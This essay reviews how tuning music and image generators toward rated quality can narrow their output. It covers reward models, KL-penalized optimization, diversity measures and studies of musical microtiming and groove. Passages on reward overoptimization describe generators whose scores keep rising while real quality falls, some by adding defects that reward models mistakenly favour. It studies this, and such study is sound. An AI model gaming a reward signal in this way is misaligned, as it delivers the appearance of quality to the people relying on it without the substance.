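# Does Optimizing Generative Music and Art for Quality Remove What People Value?

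## What does it mean to optimize a generative model for quality?

Generative models of music and images learn from large collections of recordings, scores or pictures and then produce new ones, usually from a short written prompt. Many developers add a later stage of training in which they adjust the model until its output gets higher ratings from people, or from a program that predicts people's ratings. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) did this with a small piano generator from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm to find out how it affects the music. The generator writes a few bars of notes, a software piano turns them into a ten-second clip, and a program predicts how much listeners would enjoy the clip. Training then makes clips with high predicted ratings more likely.

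The worry about this stage is that it removes irregularity. A pianist might linger before a chord, or a photographer might leave half the frame dark. If raters on average score tidier versions slightly higher, a model tuned on their ratings may stop producing the irregular ones. Judging whether this is a problem requires some knowledge of exactly what developers optimize.

### From ratings to a reward model

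The base model is the generator before tuning. It is trained to imitate existing work. For instance, given part of a piece, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and training raises the probability of what the real piece contains. Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, argue that this captures the surface patterns of music but misses what makes it pleasing or moving. A model that imitates its training data faithfully also reproduces the dull pieces and bad recordings in that data.

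To steer a model toward its better outputs, developers collect human judgments, either as ratings or as choices between two outputs. *DRAGON* (2025) describes a modest set of ratings, in which 63 people gave 1,676 generated pieces a total of 2,301 ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. A listener's rating of one clip depends partly on the other clips in the batch, a known weakness that Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*. Choices avoid some of this problem because the listener only has to pick the better of two.

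A reward model is a model trained on such ratings or choices to predict how much people will like an output. With ratings, developers fit it by shrinking the gap between the predicted and the actual mark. With choices they mostly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score the reward model gives to output A. If two outputs have equal scores, the chance that a person picks A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other outputs.

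The formula can't distinguish divided taste from indifference. If 60 people in 100 choose A over B, the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.4 points. If half the audience loves A and loathes B while the other half feels the reverse, the lead is zero, just as it would be if nobody had a preference. Jonason and colleagues similarly criticize predictors of average ratings for treating a judgment that varies between listeners as universal. Researchers can fit scores person by person, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does for the 631 most active users in a large collection of image choices, but the reward models that developers usually tune against give each output one score for everybody.

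### Two routes of tuning

Preference optimization means tuning a generator toward outputs that people prefer or that a reward model scores highly. One method is reinforcement learning. In the version used in the piano example, the generator produces several outputs for the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and training makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

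Nothing in that recipe stops the generator from drifting toward odd outputs that happen to score well. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a term that charges the tuned model for moving away from the base model. In the form that Herremans and Roy give, training looks for the model π that achieves the

maximum of E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where x is a prompt, y an output, E the average over prompts and outputs, and β a number the developer chooses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, takes the outputs of the tuned model and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under the tuned model than under the base model. It is zero when the two models are identical. Suppose a tuned model kept a random half of the base model's outputs, in their old proportions, and dropped the rest. The divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and a gain in average score larger than 0.69β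 would more than pay for it. So the penalty limits the loss of variety without forbidding it.

Reward overoptimization occurs when a model is tuned so far that its predicted score keeps rising while what the score is meant to measure levels off or falls. *TuneJury* (2026), which presents a small open reward model for music, reports a similar case. Optimizing two generators against the learned score raised the average score for both. The generator that started with low scores also moved closer to a reference set of music and to its prompts, but the one that started higher moved away from both. Optimizing for the score can evidently help up to a point. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a review of the field, finds that audio papers seldom mention overoptimization explicitly.

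The other route, direct preference optimization or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the generator on pairs, each with a winner w and a loser l. It minimizes

−log sigmoid( β log[π(w)/π_base(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_base(l)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with an output's score replaced by β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under the base model. The substitution follows from the formula for the optimal solution to the reinforcement learning objective, and β still controls how close the tuned model stays to the base model.

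Either people or automatic raters can label the pairs. *FestDPO* (2026) uses 851,293 pairs labeled by users of an image generator, while *DiffRhythm+* (2025), a system for full-length songs, uses two automatic raters to pick the winners and losers. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) takes its reward from general audio-language models that grade each piece against a rubric. Both music generators are therefore optimized for other models' predictions of listeners' taste, rather than for listeners' own judgments.

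### The reward models that recur

Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics supplied the score in the piano example and was one of the two raters in DiffRhythm+. Tjandra and colleagues had 158 raters mark about 97,000 clips, a third of them music, from 1 to 10 on four scales:

- Production quality covers technical matters such as clarity, dynamics and the balance of frequencies.
- Production complexity is the number of audio components in the mix.
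- Content enjoyment is open-ended and takes in emotional impact, skill, originality and personal taste.
- Content usefulness is how likely a maker of online videos would be to use the clip.

Each clip received three ratings. The model learns from excerpts of at most ten seconds, and it scores a longer recording by averaging the scores of successive ten-second windows. The return of a theme after two minutes therefore cannot raise the score. The rater instructions for production quality describe good audio as having gradual changes of volume instead of abrupt jumps, which suits podcasts better than music with sudden accents, such as Beethoven's. But they also ask for well-preserved nuances of loudness, and the enjoyment scale mentions creativity, so the guidelines do not simply favor blandness.

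Predicted enjoyment correlates with human enjoyment ratings at 0.75 on real music and at 0.66 on a set of mostly generated clips. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of generated pieces. The Audiobox enjoyment score picked the piece that people had chosen 64% of the time on one dataset and 72% on another, where chance would give 50%. The paper's own best model reached 78% on the second dataset. When new annotators judged the pairs in that second dataset, they agreed with the original verdicts on musicality about 75% of the time, so a predictor that ignores who is listening may have little room to improve.

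For images, PickScore is the older of two common options. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which users typed a prompt, saw two images and chose one. A new image then replaced the one they rejected. The researchers trained PickScore on more than half a million of these choices. It predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing (ties count for half). The human figure needs some care because the annotators did not know what the user had hoped to get. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore sometimes gives a higher score to the better-looking image than to the one that follows the prompt.

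HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) is newer and larger, and was trained on 1.17 million comparisons, which include real photographs as well as generated images. It predicts a mean and a spread instead of a single score, so uncertain judgments count for less. On its own test set, it picks the image people preferred 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for PickScore. On PickScore's test set, HPSv3 leads by less, 72.8% to 70.5%.

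Two steps in making HPSv3 are relevant to variety. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and apart from choices taken directly from users of the image service Midjourney, only pairs with more than 95% annotator confidence were used for training. This gives clean labels but removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ. An earlier aesthetic predictor also filtered the photographs, keeping the top tenth in each category, so its scores helped set the upper end of HPSv3's scale.

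### Measuring variety, and distance from real music

To measure how much a model's outputs differ, researchers first use a neural network to turn each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar outputs have embeddings close together. The simplest measure is the average distance between pairs of embeddings. This average is easy to interpret, but it increases less and less as variety grows. For example, if a large sample is split into equal groups, with identical items within each group and nothing in common between groups, the average dissimilarity is 0.5 with two groups, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight.

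Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that does not flatten out. They write the similarities between all n outputs into a table, with 1 for identical and 0 for wholly different, divide it by n, compute its eigenvalues λ and take

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The result is an effective number of distinct items. It ranges from 1, when all outputs are the same, to n, when no two have anything in common. In the example above, it is 2, 4 and 8. A generator of random noise might score very high on it, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a measure of quality.

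Both measures compare whole outputs with one another, and both depend on which features the embedding captures. A sharp fall in them is called diversity collapse. They do not show how much the music varies within each clip. Output is over-regularized when it varies less in timing, loudness, composition, color or mood than its audience would choose. Either problem can in principle occur without the other. A generator could produce a thousand different melodies, all in strict time and at one volume, or repeat one expressive performance a thousand times.

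Papers on music generation also report the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which measures how far a set of generated clips lies from a set of real music. Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, give the formula:

FAD = ‖μ_r − μ_t‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_t − 2√(Σ_r Σ_t))

Each μ is the average embedding of one set, real or generated, and each Σ is the covariance, which describes how that set spreads around its average. The first part grows when the average of the generated music differs from that of real music, and the second grows when the spread differs. A lower FAD means the generated set is closer to the real one. A loss of variety should therefore raise FAD, but hiss in the audio should raise it too.

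Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, designed the measure (FAD) to judge music enhancement, the cleaning up of degraded recordings, and found a correlation of 0.52 with how people perceive distortions. FAD matches listeners' preferences for generated music much less closely. Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, ranked seven generators by listeners' choices and by FAD, and found a rank correlation of 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) also warns of this weakness. The problem comes partly from the embedding, as *MuQ-Eval* (2026) notes, and partly from the reference set. Gui and colleagues found that captions for 39% of the clips in MusicCaps, a popular reference set, describe poor sound. With the usual embedding and MusicCaps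 as the reference set, four of the five clips furthest from the reference were bagpipe music.

Huang and colleagues suggest a replacement that reached 0.62, still on only seven generators. One of the tests they used to choose it counts small random changes in note timing and pitch as damage, so a good metric must give the altered music a lower score. Random jitter differs from a player's deliberate delay, but the test is based on the assumption that departures from the written timing are errors.

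People don't always prefer outputs that are closer to real examples. Kirstain and colleagues compared nine image generator setups using the visual counterpart of FAD and found that its ratings were nearly the opposite of human preferences, with a correlation of −0.90. They suspect that people liked the more vivid pictures, which look less like ordinary photographs.

### What "value" can mean, and the three links of the claim

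The word "value" covers several things here, including a rating at first hearing or sight and fit to what a person asked for. Huang and colleagues isolated the first by hiding the prompt from listeners and asking which clip sounded better. In the data for CMI-RewardBench, Ma and colleagues collected separate votes on musicality and on fit to the request, whereas a PickScore user's click combines both kinds of judgment.

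Lasting attachment, the kind that makes someone return to a record for twenty years, differs from immediate preference. Herremans and Roy stress that musical preferences grow out of personal experience and emotional association and change over time, but Audiobox Aesthetics, PickScore and HPSv3 are all trained on judgments made on the spot. A tuned model could therefore earn higher first ratings while its output inspires less lasting attachment, and these scores would not detect the loss.

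The claim that tuning removes what people value depends on three conditions. Tuning must reduce variation, either within a work or between works. People must value the lost variation, in one of the senses above. And the ratings used in tuning must not reflect the loss, because if raters gave lower scores for it, training would push the model to keep the variation.

The last link looks more plausible for some losses than for others. A rater who hears one clip, or compares two, can't notice that the hundredth clip resembles the first, so diversity can collapse without affecting the ratings. Stiff timing or flat loudness within a clip is audible in ten seconds, so the ratings might well reflect it if listeners mind.

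## Why would chasing a higher score make outputs more alike?

Some of the pressure toward sameness comes from the training objective. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that, with settings common for language models, the best solution to the objective often puts nearly all its probability on one kind of output. Better engineering would not help in that case, because a developer who solved the objective perfectly, with good data and unlimited computing power, would still get this narrow model. Further pressure comes from the scores, which depend on who did the rating and how well the reward model learned from their ratings.

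### The optimum of the penalized objective

Written out for a single prompt, the quantity that training with a KL penalty maximizes is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_base(y)]

where the sums run over all possible outputs y and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), a paper on language models, derives the solution in a few lines. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one output to another brings no gain. The derivative with respect to π(y) therefore has the same value c for every output:

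r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π_base(y)] + 1) = c

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned model starts from the base model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. DPO aims at the same optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the result as an update of belief, with the base model as the starting belief and the score as evidence. A smaller β makes the evidence count for more.

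Suppose a piano generator produces 50% of its clips in steady time, 30% with lingering chords and 20% with long silences. The reward model gives these styles 7.0, 6.8 and 6.0 points. The formula then yields the following shares:

| | Steady | Lingering | Silences | Average score | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 6.74 | 2.8 |
| β = 1 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 6.85 | 2.4 |
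| β = 0.1 | 92% | 8% | 0.002% | 6.98 | 1.3 |
| β = 0.04 | 99.6% | 0.4% | about 0% | 7.00 | 1.0 |

The last column is the Vendi score, assuming the three styles have nothing in common. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the average score by 0.13 points but reduces variety by nearly half. Lowering it further to 0.04 adds only another 0.014 points and nearly eliminates the lingering style, which scored just 0.2 points below the best.

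Tuning can turn a slight preference among raters into nearly uniform output. If the scores are on a Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.2 points means that 55 people in 100 prefer the steady clip to the lingering one. If the base model produced only these two styles, equally often, the tuned model at β = 1 would produce the steady style 55% of the time, matching the raters' preferences. At β = 0.1 that share would rise to 88%, and at β = 0.04 to more than 99%.

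Developers often set β much lower. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. They calculate that, at this value, if two outputs are equally likely under the base model, a 0.1-point gap in score makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so β is hard to interpret without knowing the range of scores. The researchers also trained small models on toy problems to check the theory. With a low β, the models collapsed onto the highest-scoring option. With a high β, they kept more of the good options but also more of the bad ones.

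Tuning can promote a style that was initially rare and then narrow the output to it. Two styles are equally likely after tuning when the gap in their scores equals β times the gap in their log base probabilities. For example, a style with a 20% share that scored 0.2 points above one with a 50% share would overtake it once β fell below about 0.22.

With the penalty, every option the base model can produce keeps some probability, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves. The paper presents this as avoiding mode collapse, the usual machine learning term for diversity collapse. In the example, though, the style with long silences would turn up in about one clip in 60,000 at β = 0.1, so in practice a listener would never hear it. Without any penalty, only the style with the highest average reward survives, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *DiverseGRPO*.

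### One score for people who disagree

The formula magnifies whatever gaps the scores contain. Some of those gaps come from averaging over people who want different things.

Take the timing slack in a piano clip, meaning how far the notes stray from the beat. Half the listeners want 0 milliseconds and half want 30, and their dislike grows with the square of the distance from what they want. At a slack of t, the average dislike is

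½[t² + (30 − t)²] = (t − 15)² + 225

Average dislike is lowest at 15 milliseconds, where everyone's dislike is 225. At 0 milliseconds, half the audience has a dislike of 0 and the other half has a dislike of 900, so the average is 450. A reward model that predicts the mean rating will therefore score 15 milliseconds highest, even though it is neither group's favorite.

This result depends heavily on squaring the distance. If dislike grew in proportion to the distance itself, the compromise would have the same average as every other setting between 0 and 30 milliseconds. Averaging also produces a bland middle only when people find the middle tolerable. If liking fell off along a bell curve with a standard deviation under 15 milliseconds, so that listeners got little enjoyment from a near miss, the average would have two peaks, one close to each group's favorite.

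It also matters whether developers collect ratings or choices, because ratings can pull a model toward the middle while choices can pull it toward the majority. Offered any two settings between 0 and 30, the first group picks the smaller and the second picks the larger. If the groups are the same size and everyone chooses consistently, each comparison ends in a tie, and a Bradley-Terry model gives the whole range the same score. If the groups are 55% and 45%, the larger group wins every comparison, so the highest score goes to its favorite rather than to the compromise.

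In 2006 Johannes Hönekopp proposed a way to measure how much of people's taste is shared and how much is private. Each person rates the same set of pictures twice. Taste is shared to the extent that everyone rates some pictures higher than others, and private to the extent that one person consistently likes a picture more than others do. The second rating distinguishes a stable personal preference from a careless answer. Hönekopp found that shared and private taste contributed about equally to judgments of faces.

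Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to abstract art. They showed 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna and none of them art experts, 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces, and repeated the session a week later. Private taste made up about 75% of taste in the paintings, compared with 40% for the faces. Each viewer's ratings of the paintings correlated at 0.71 between the two sessions, so the viewers were not answering at random, but two different viewers' ratings correlated at only about 0.2.

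In the same data, shared preferences accounted for 15.9% of the variation in ratings of paintings when viewers rated by their own taste. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted the average rating would therefore correlate at only about 0.40 with an individual viewer's ratings. For faces, where shared preferences accounted for 44.7% of the variation, the correlation would be 0.67.

Leder and colleagues asked about half the women to ignore their own taste and rate the pictures as other people would. This instruction made little difference for the paintings. The private share fell from 74% to 68% on one of the paper's two indices, so the women still disagreed about what others would like. Developers often make a similar request when their guidelines ask raters to judge general quality.

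Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, which compared preferences for faces, landscapes, buildings and artworks. Viewers rated the pictures and also pressed keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen, as the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics describes in *Beautiful nature* (2018). Faces again showed the most agreement. In *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, Chamberlain (2022) puts agreement in this line of work at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art. These percentages are on a different scale from Leder's, but both studies find the least agreement about art. A single score for everybody should therefore lose less information about individual taste on portraits and landscapes, which people often ask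 image generators to make, than on abstract compositions.

Private taste doesn't have to divide people into opposing groups, as in the timing example. In *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, people rated everyday images, such as beaches and books, and everyday sounds, such as doorbells and dripping water. They differed systematically mainly in how close their taste was to the average, and people with typical taste in images tended to have typical taste in sounds too. An average score would serve many such people fairly well. But the evidence is thinner for music than for everyday sounds. Frank and Harrison (2026), in *Modeling individual differences in chord pleasantness judgments*, point out that relatively little is known about how listeners differ even in judging chords.

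### The pull of the familiar

Raters may also favor the familiar over something equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and measured it in text. They use a base model's probability for a response as a gauge of how typical the response is, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_base(y)

leaving out a noise term. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good responses gets the higher score. Putting this reward into the optimum formula gives

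π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

An exponent above 1 exaggerates the base model's existing tendencies. If the three piano styles were equally good and α equaled β, the exponent would be 2, and the shares of 50, 30 and 20% would become about 66, 24 and 11%. If β were a fifth of α, the steady style's share would rise to 95%. Here the narrowing favors the most common style, but under the general formula a rare style can win.

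To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot responses that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal marks for correctness, the more typical response tended to get the higher mark for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Moving a response from one standard deviation less typical than the other in its pair to one standard deviation more typical raised its chance of getting the higher helpfulness mark by 17 to 19 percentage points.

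The effect is sizable, but it may not all be bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or grammar, and a base model is likely to give clear, grammatical writing a higher probability. The estimate also uses the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, the matching α would be closer to 0.006. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in practice.

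A broader check on four datasets, with five base models, found that the preferred response was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The lowest figures are close to chance, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people. Where raters do prefer typical responses, collecting more data should not remove the bias, since adding raters with the same preference only gives a more precise estimate of it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about both typicality bias and differences between annotators.

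Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for music or images. Older research on pictures gives some reason to expect that chasing a higher score would make images more regular. Chamberlain's review reports that viewers on average prefer symmetrical dot patterns to irregular ones and objects near the center of a frame to objects off to the side, and that Western viewers tend to prefer blue and saturated colors. Adults prefer symmetry but four-year-olds do not, which suggests that exposure plays a part. Individuals also differ a lot, and a person who likes symmetry in one kind of picture may not like it in another.

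The evidence from generated images is less favorable to typicality bias. In the Pick-a-Pic comparison of image generators, people preferred setups whose output was further from ordinary photographs. This doesn't refute typicality bias in images, because an image can be unlike an ordinary photograph and still be typical for a particular base model. But it does make it risky to apply a number from chatbot responses to pictures or piano clips.

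### Errors in the score

A reward model also makes mistakes, and tuning against it favors outputs whose scores are mistakenly high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) demonstrated this with text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimized against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

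Simple curves described the result. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the real gain was roughly

- d(a − b·d) when they generated many responses and kept the one with the highest score
- d(a − b·log d) when they used reinforcement learning

Here a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method. In the first case, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Bigger reward models and more training data allowed more optimization before the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, adding a KL penalty did not increase real quality at a given distance from the base model, so it worked much like stopping early.

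These curves describe falling quality, which is a separate problem from sameness. The optimum formula connects the two, because an error in a score has the same effect as a real preference. Suppose people like two styles equally, but the reward model overrates one by 0.2 points. At β = 0.04, the tuned model will produce that style more than 99% of the time. Such errors are most likely where taste is divided and the training data provides little evidence. HPSv3's training data, for example, excludes most pairs on which annotators disagreed, so the model has to judge close calls by extrapolating from clearer cases.

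Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, add an explanation that applies to image generators. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that some prompts allow higher scores than others. Yet the usual loss subtracts the score from a target that is the same for every prompt. If a prompt's best acceptable image scores below the target, they argue, training pushes the score past what a good image can reach by adding defects that the reward model happens to score highly.

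The constant target can't directly make outputs more alike. It drops out of the gradient, so a different constant would give exactly the same updates. The remaining argument is that nothing in the loss stops training on a prompt once its images are as good as they can get.

Their experiments show that raising one score can lower others. They tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, on CLIP alone, which scores how well an image matches its prompt. After 400 steps the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while two scores that predict human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Each reward model also produced its own defects. Training on HPS, an earlier version of HPSv3, led to oversaturated colors and vertical stripes, while training on CLIP led to pixelated textures. These defects also make outputs more alike, because images of quite different subjects come to share them.

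The evidence that uneven ceilings are the main cause is weaker. Ba and colleagues gave each prompt its own target without using the rest of their method. Between 28% and 30% of the images then scored higher than the untuned model's on both of the reward models they consider reliable, compared with 26% to 30% for ordinary weighted mixtures of rewards. Their full method, which also discards reward models that start to cause defects, reached 48%. Ten annotators preferred its images to the untuned model's 76% of the time.

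### Must outputs narrow, and would people mind?

This narrowing depends on the styles getting different scores. If the reward model gives several styles the same score, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for each, and they keep their base proportions at any β. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a version of this for equally rewarded options under a KL penalty. If all three piano styles had scored 7.0, their shares would have stayed at 50, 30 and 20%. Tuning on equal scores also won't make a style more common if the base model rarely produces it.

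Real training does not always reach the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that settle on a few solutions even when many others earn the same or nearly the same reward. By contrast, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that language models trained to imitate examples can be more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. That result concerns imitation, not preference optimization, but it means that a base model's variety is not always the right amount. Some of the variety that tuning removes may be errors, such as wrong notes or malformed hands.

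The formula also doesn't inherently favor regularity. If the lingering style had scored highest, tuning would have filled the output with lingering chords. Predicting stiff timing or flat loudness requires a separate reason why regular versions would score higher, such as a compromise between raters, a preference for the familiar or a flaw in the reward model. All three are plausible, but for musical timing, the compromise between raters is so far only an invented example, and the evidence for a preference for the familiar comes from text.

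Sameness by itself also doesn't mean that people will like the result less. Suppose 55% of users prefer one style and 45% another, and the base model produces each half the time. Users who ask for a single output get the style they prefer 50% of the time. If tuning leaves only the majority's style, that rises to 55%. But if users ask for four outputs and keep the best, the base model does better, because 94% of them would find at least one in the style they prefer, compared with 55% with the tuned model.

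## Do listeners prefer played timing to exact timing?

Musicians seldom play exactly on the beat, but music software can put every note there. Tuning a generator on ratings will push it toward whichever timing raters prefer. Since about 2010, researchers have studied that preference by moving the notes in jazz, funk or rock rhythms by a few milliseconds and asking people to rate the result. They call these small deviations from the exact beat microtiming. Most are within about 50 milliseconds, so the term doesn't cover the broader slowing and hurrying of a solo pianist. Researchers usually ask about groove, the pleasant urge to move with a rhythm.

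### Two theories of groove

In 1987 the ethnomusicologist Charles Keil proposed that small discrepancies between players make music swing. He called them participatory discrepancies because he thought they invite the listener to join in. In his account, groove comes from the performance rather than the composition, because a bassist and a drummer stay together but slightly out of phase and have to work out the groove again each time they play. Keil originally included discrepancies of pitch, tone color and loudness, but by 2010 he defined them by when notes start and stop.

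Kilchenmann and Senn (2015), in *Microtiming in Swing and Funk affects the body movement behavior*, quote his 1995 claim that these discrepancies are "most certainly where the power of music comes from". Many jazz musicians hold similar views. The pianist Fred Hersch, whom they also quote, described metronomic time that is correct "but doesn't make you want to dance".

Merker (2014) argues in *Groove or swing as distributed rhythmic consonance* that dancers must predict when the beat will come to move exactly on it, and that an evenly spaced pulse makes the next beat perfectly predictable. People do this most easily at around 120 beats per minute, which is also the natural tempo of walking. On this view, a late snare drum only makes the beat harder to predict, so for a given rhythm, exact timing should groove more than played timing. Researchers call this the exactitude hypothesis. Merker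 doesn't think a regular pulse is enough for groove, since some rhythms over the same pulse work much better than others.

Wildly exaggerated timing could sound bad under either theory. To tell the theories apart, we need to compare a performance as played with the same performance quantized, meaning its notes are moved exactly onto the beat or its subdivisions.

It also matters what the deviations consist of. For any kind of note, such as all the snare strokes in a recording, one can write

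deviation = pattern + fluctuation

where the pattern is the average deviation for that kind of note and the fluctuation is whatever remains. A drummer who always plays the snare 10 milliseconds late has a pattern. Much of the fluctuation is probably error, because human timing has limits. But as Sogorski, Geisel and Priesemann (2018) point out in *Correlated microtiming deviations in jazz and rock music*, musicians also deviate on purpose, and a single deliberate delay would count as fluctuation here. The experiments manipulate different parts of this sum, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

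### Scaling a real performance up and down

*The Effect of Expert Performance Microtiming on Listeners' Experience of Groove* (Senn, Kilchenmann and colleagues, 2016) tested Keil's theory under favorable conditions, using timing deviations that arose between real players. A professional bassist and drummer who had worked together for years improvised a funk pattern at 100 beats per minute and a swing pattern at 150, with a metronome in their headphones. The musicians chose the passages they thought had the best groove, and the researchers took a 20-second excerpt from each recording.

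The researchers then measured how far each note lay from the metronomic grid. For each version, they multiplied all the deviations by a single factor, using eleven factors from 0 (fully quantized) through 1 (as played) to 2 (doubled). A note that the bassist played 15 milliseconds early was 6 milliseconds early at a factor of 0.4 and 30 milliseconds early at a factor of 2.

This procedure scales pattern and fluctuation together. In the swing recording, for example, the drummer's pedal-operated hi-hat typically came 33 milliseconds early, the ride cymbal 14 milliseconds early and the snare drum on the grid. Quantizing removed those differences too. It kept the swing rhythm, in which each beat divides into a long note and a short one. The researchers set the grid to the players' average ratio, 2.66 to 1, because notes of equal length would no longer have been swing.

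The listeners were 79 experts, who had or were studying for a professional music degree, and 81 non-experts, mostly students of other subjects. Each listened alone, over headphones, to either the funk or the swing clips. After every clip they filled in a questionnaire with five-point scales, which the researchers used to calculate scores for the urge to move, enjoyment and irritation.

Senn and colleagues found no significant difference on any scale between any two versions from fully quantized, through the original timing, up to 20% exaggeration. Ratings fell when the deviations were exaggerated further. The largest gap was in irritation, where the version with doubled deviations scored almost one standard deviation higher than the version with deviations reduced by 60%. Keil's theory therefore fails in its strict form, because the music grooved just as well without discrepancies. The exactitude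 hypothesis also fails, because the discrepancies the musicians played didn't lower the ratings.

Experts and non-experts showed a similar pattern of responses, but the experts responded more strongly. Experts became clearly more irritated once the timing deviations were exaggerated by 40%, while non-experts did so only at 80%. Neither group was more irritated by quantized timing than by played timing.

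The size of deviation that listeners tolerate also depends on the music. The swing players deviated by more milliseconds than the funk players, yet listeners responded similarly when the researchers scaled both by the same percentage. In a follow-up, Senn, Bullerjahn and colleagues (2017), in *Rhythmic Density Affects Listeners' Emotional Response to Microtiming*, looked for a measure that would explain this. The one that worked was

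relative deviation = √(average squared deviation) / average gap between successive events

The funk performance has a typical deviation of 15.7 milliseconds and an average gap of about 172 milliseconds, which gives 9.1%. For swing, the figures are 27.2 and about 256 milliseconds, or 10.6%. Responses to the two styles fell along nearly the same curve when deviation was measured as a percentage of the average gap, but not when it was measured in milliseconds or as a share of the beat. This pattern comes from only two recordings, both by the same duo, so it is more a hypothesis than a law. But it fits older findings that the smallest irregularity people notice in a series of ticks is proportional to the gap between them, except when the gaps are very short.

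### When ratings and bodies disagree

While the same 160 people listened, two cameras filmed a table tennis ball on top of each person's headphones. Kilchenmann and Senn used the footage to measure how strongly each person's head moved in time with the music. Nobody had told them to move or that their movement would be measured.

The non-experts' movement showed no significant effect of timing. The experts moved most to the version with deviations reduced by 60%, and significantly less to the quantized version. Here are their averages beside the ratings:

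| | Quantized | Reduced by 60% | As played | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge to move, all listeners | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.43 |
| Enjoyment, all listeners | 2.97 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 2.57 |
| Irritation, all listeners | 2.08 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.07 |
| Head movement, experts | 2.93 | 3.34 | 3.15 and 3.19 | 3.32 |

The first three rows come from curves that Senn and colleagues fitted to the ratings. The last row gives measured averages on a logarithmic scale, with two figures for the original because everyone heard it twice.

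The fitted curves for the ratings also have very shallow peaks at a reduction of roughly 60%, which is only weak evidence that tight but imperfect timing is best. For the urge to move, the peak is about 0.02 points above the quantized version on a five-point scale. A fitted parabola always has a turning point, and the steep drop in ratings on the exaggerated side strongly influences where it falls.

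Experts who heard doubled timing deviations reported little urge to move but moved their heads a lot. Kilchenmann and Senn pass on a bassist's suggestion that the experts were nodding to keep track of an unclear beat. If so, head movement reflects effort as well as pleasure, and more of it doesn't always mean more groove.

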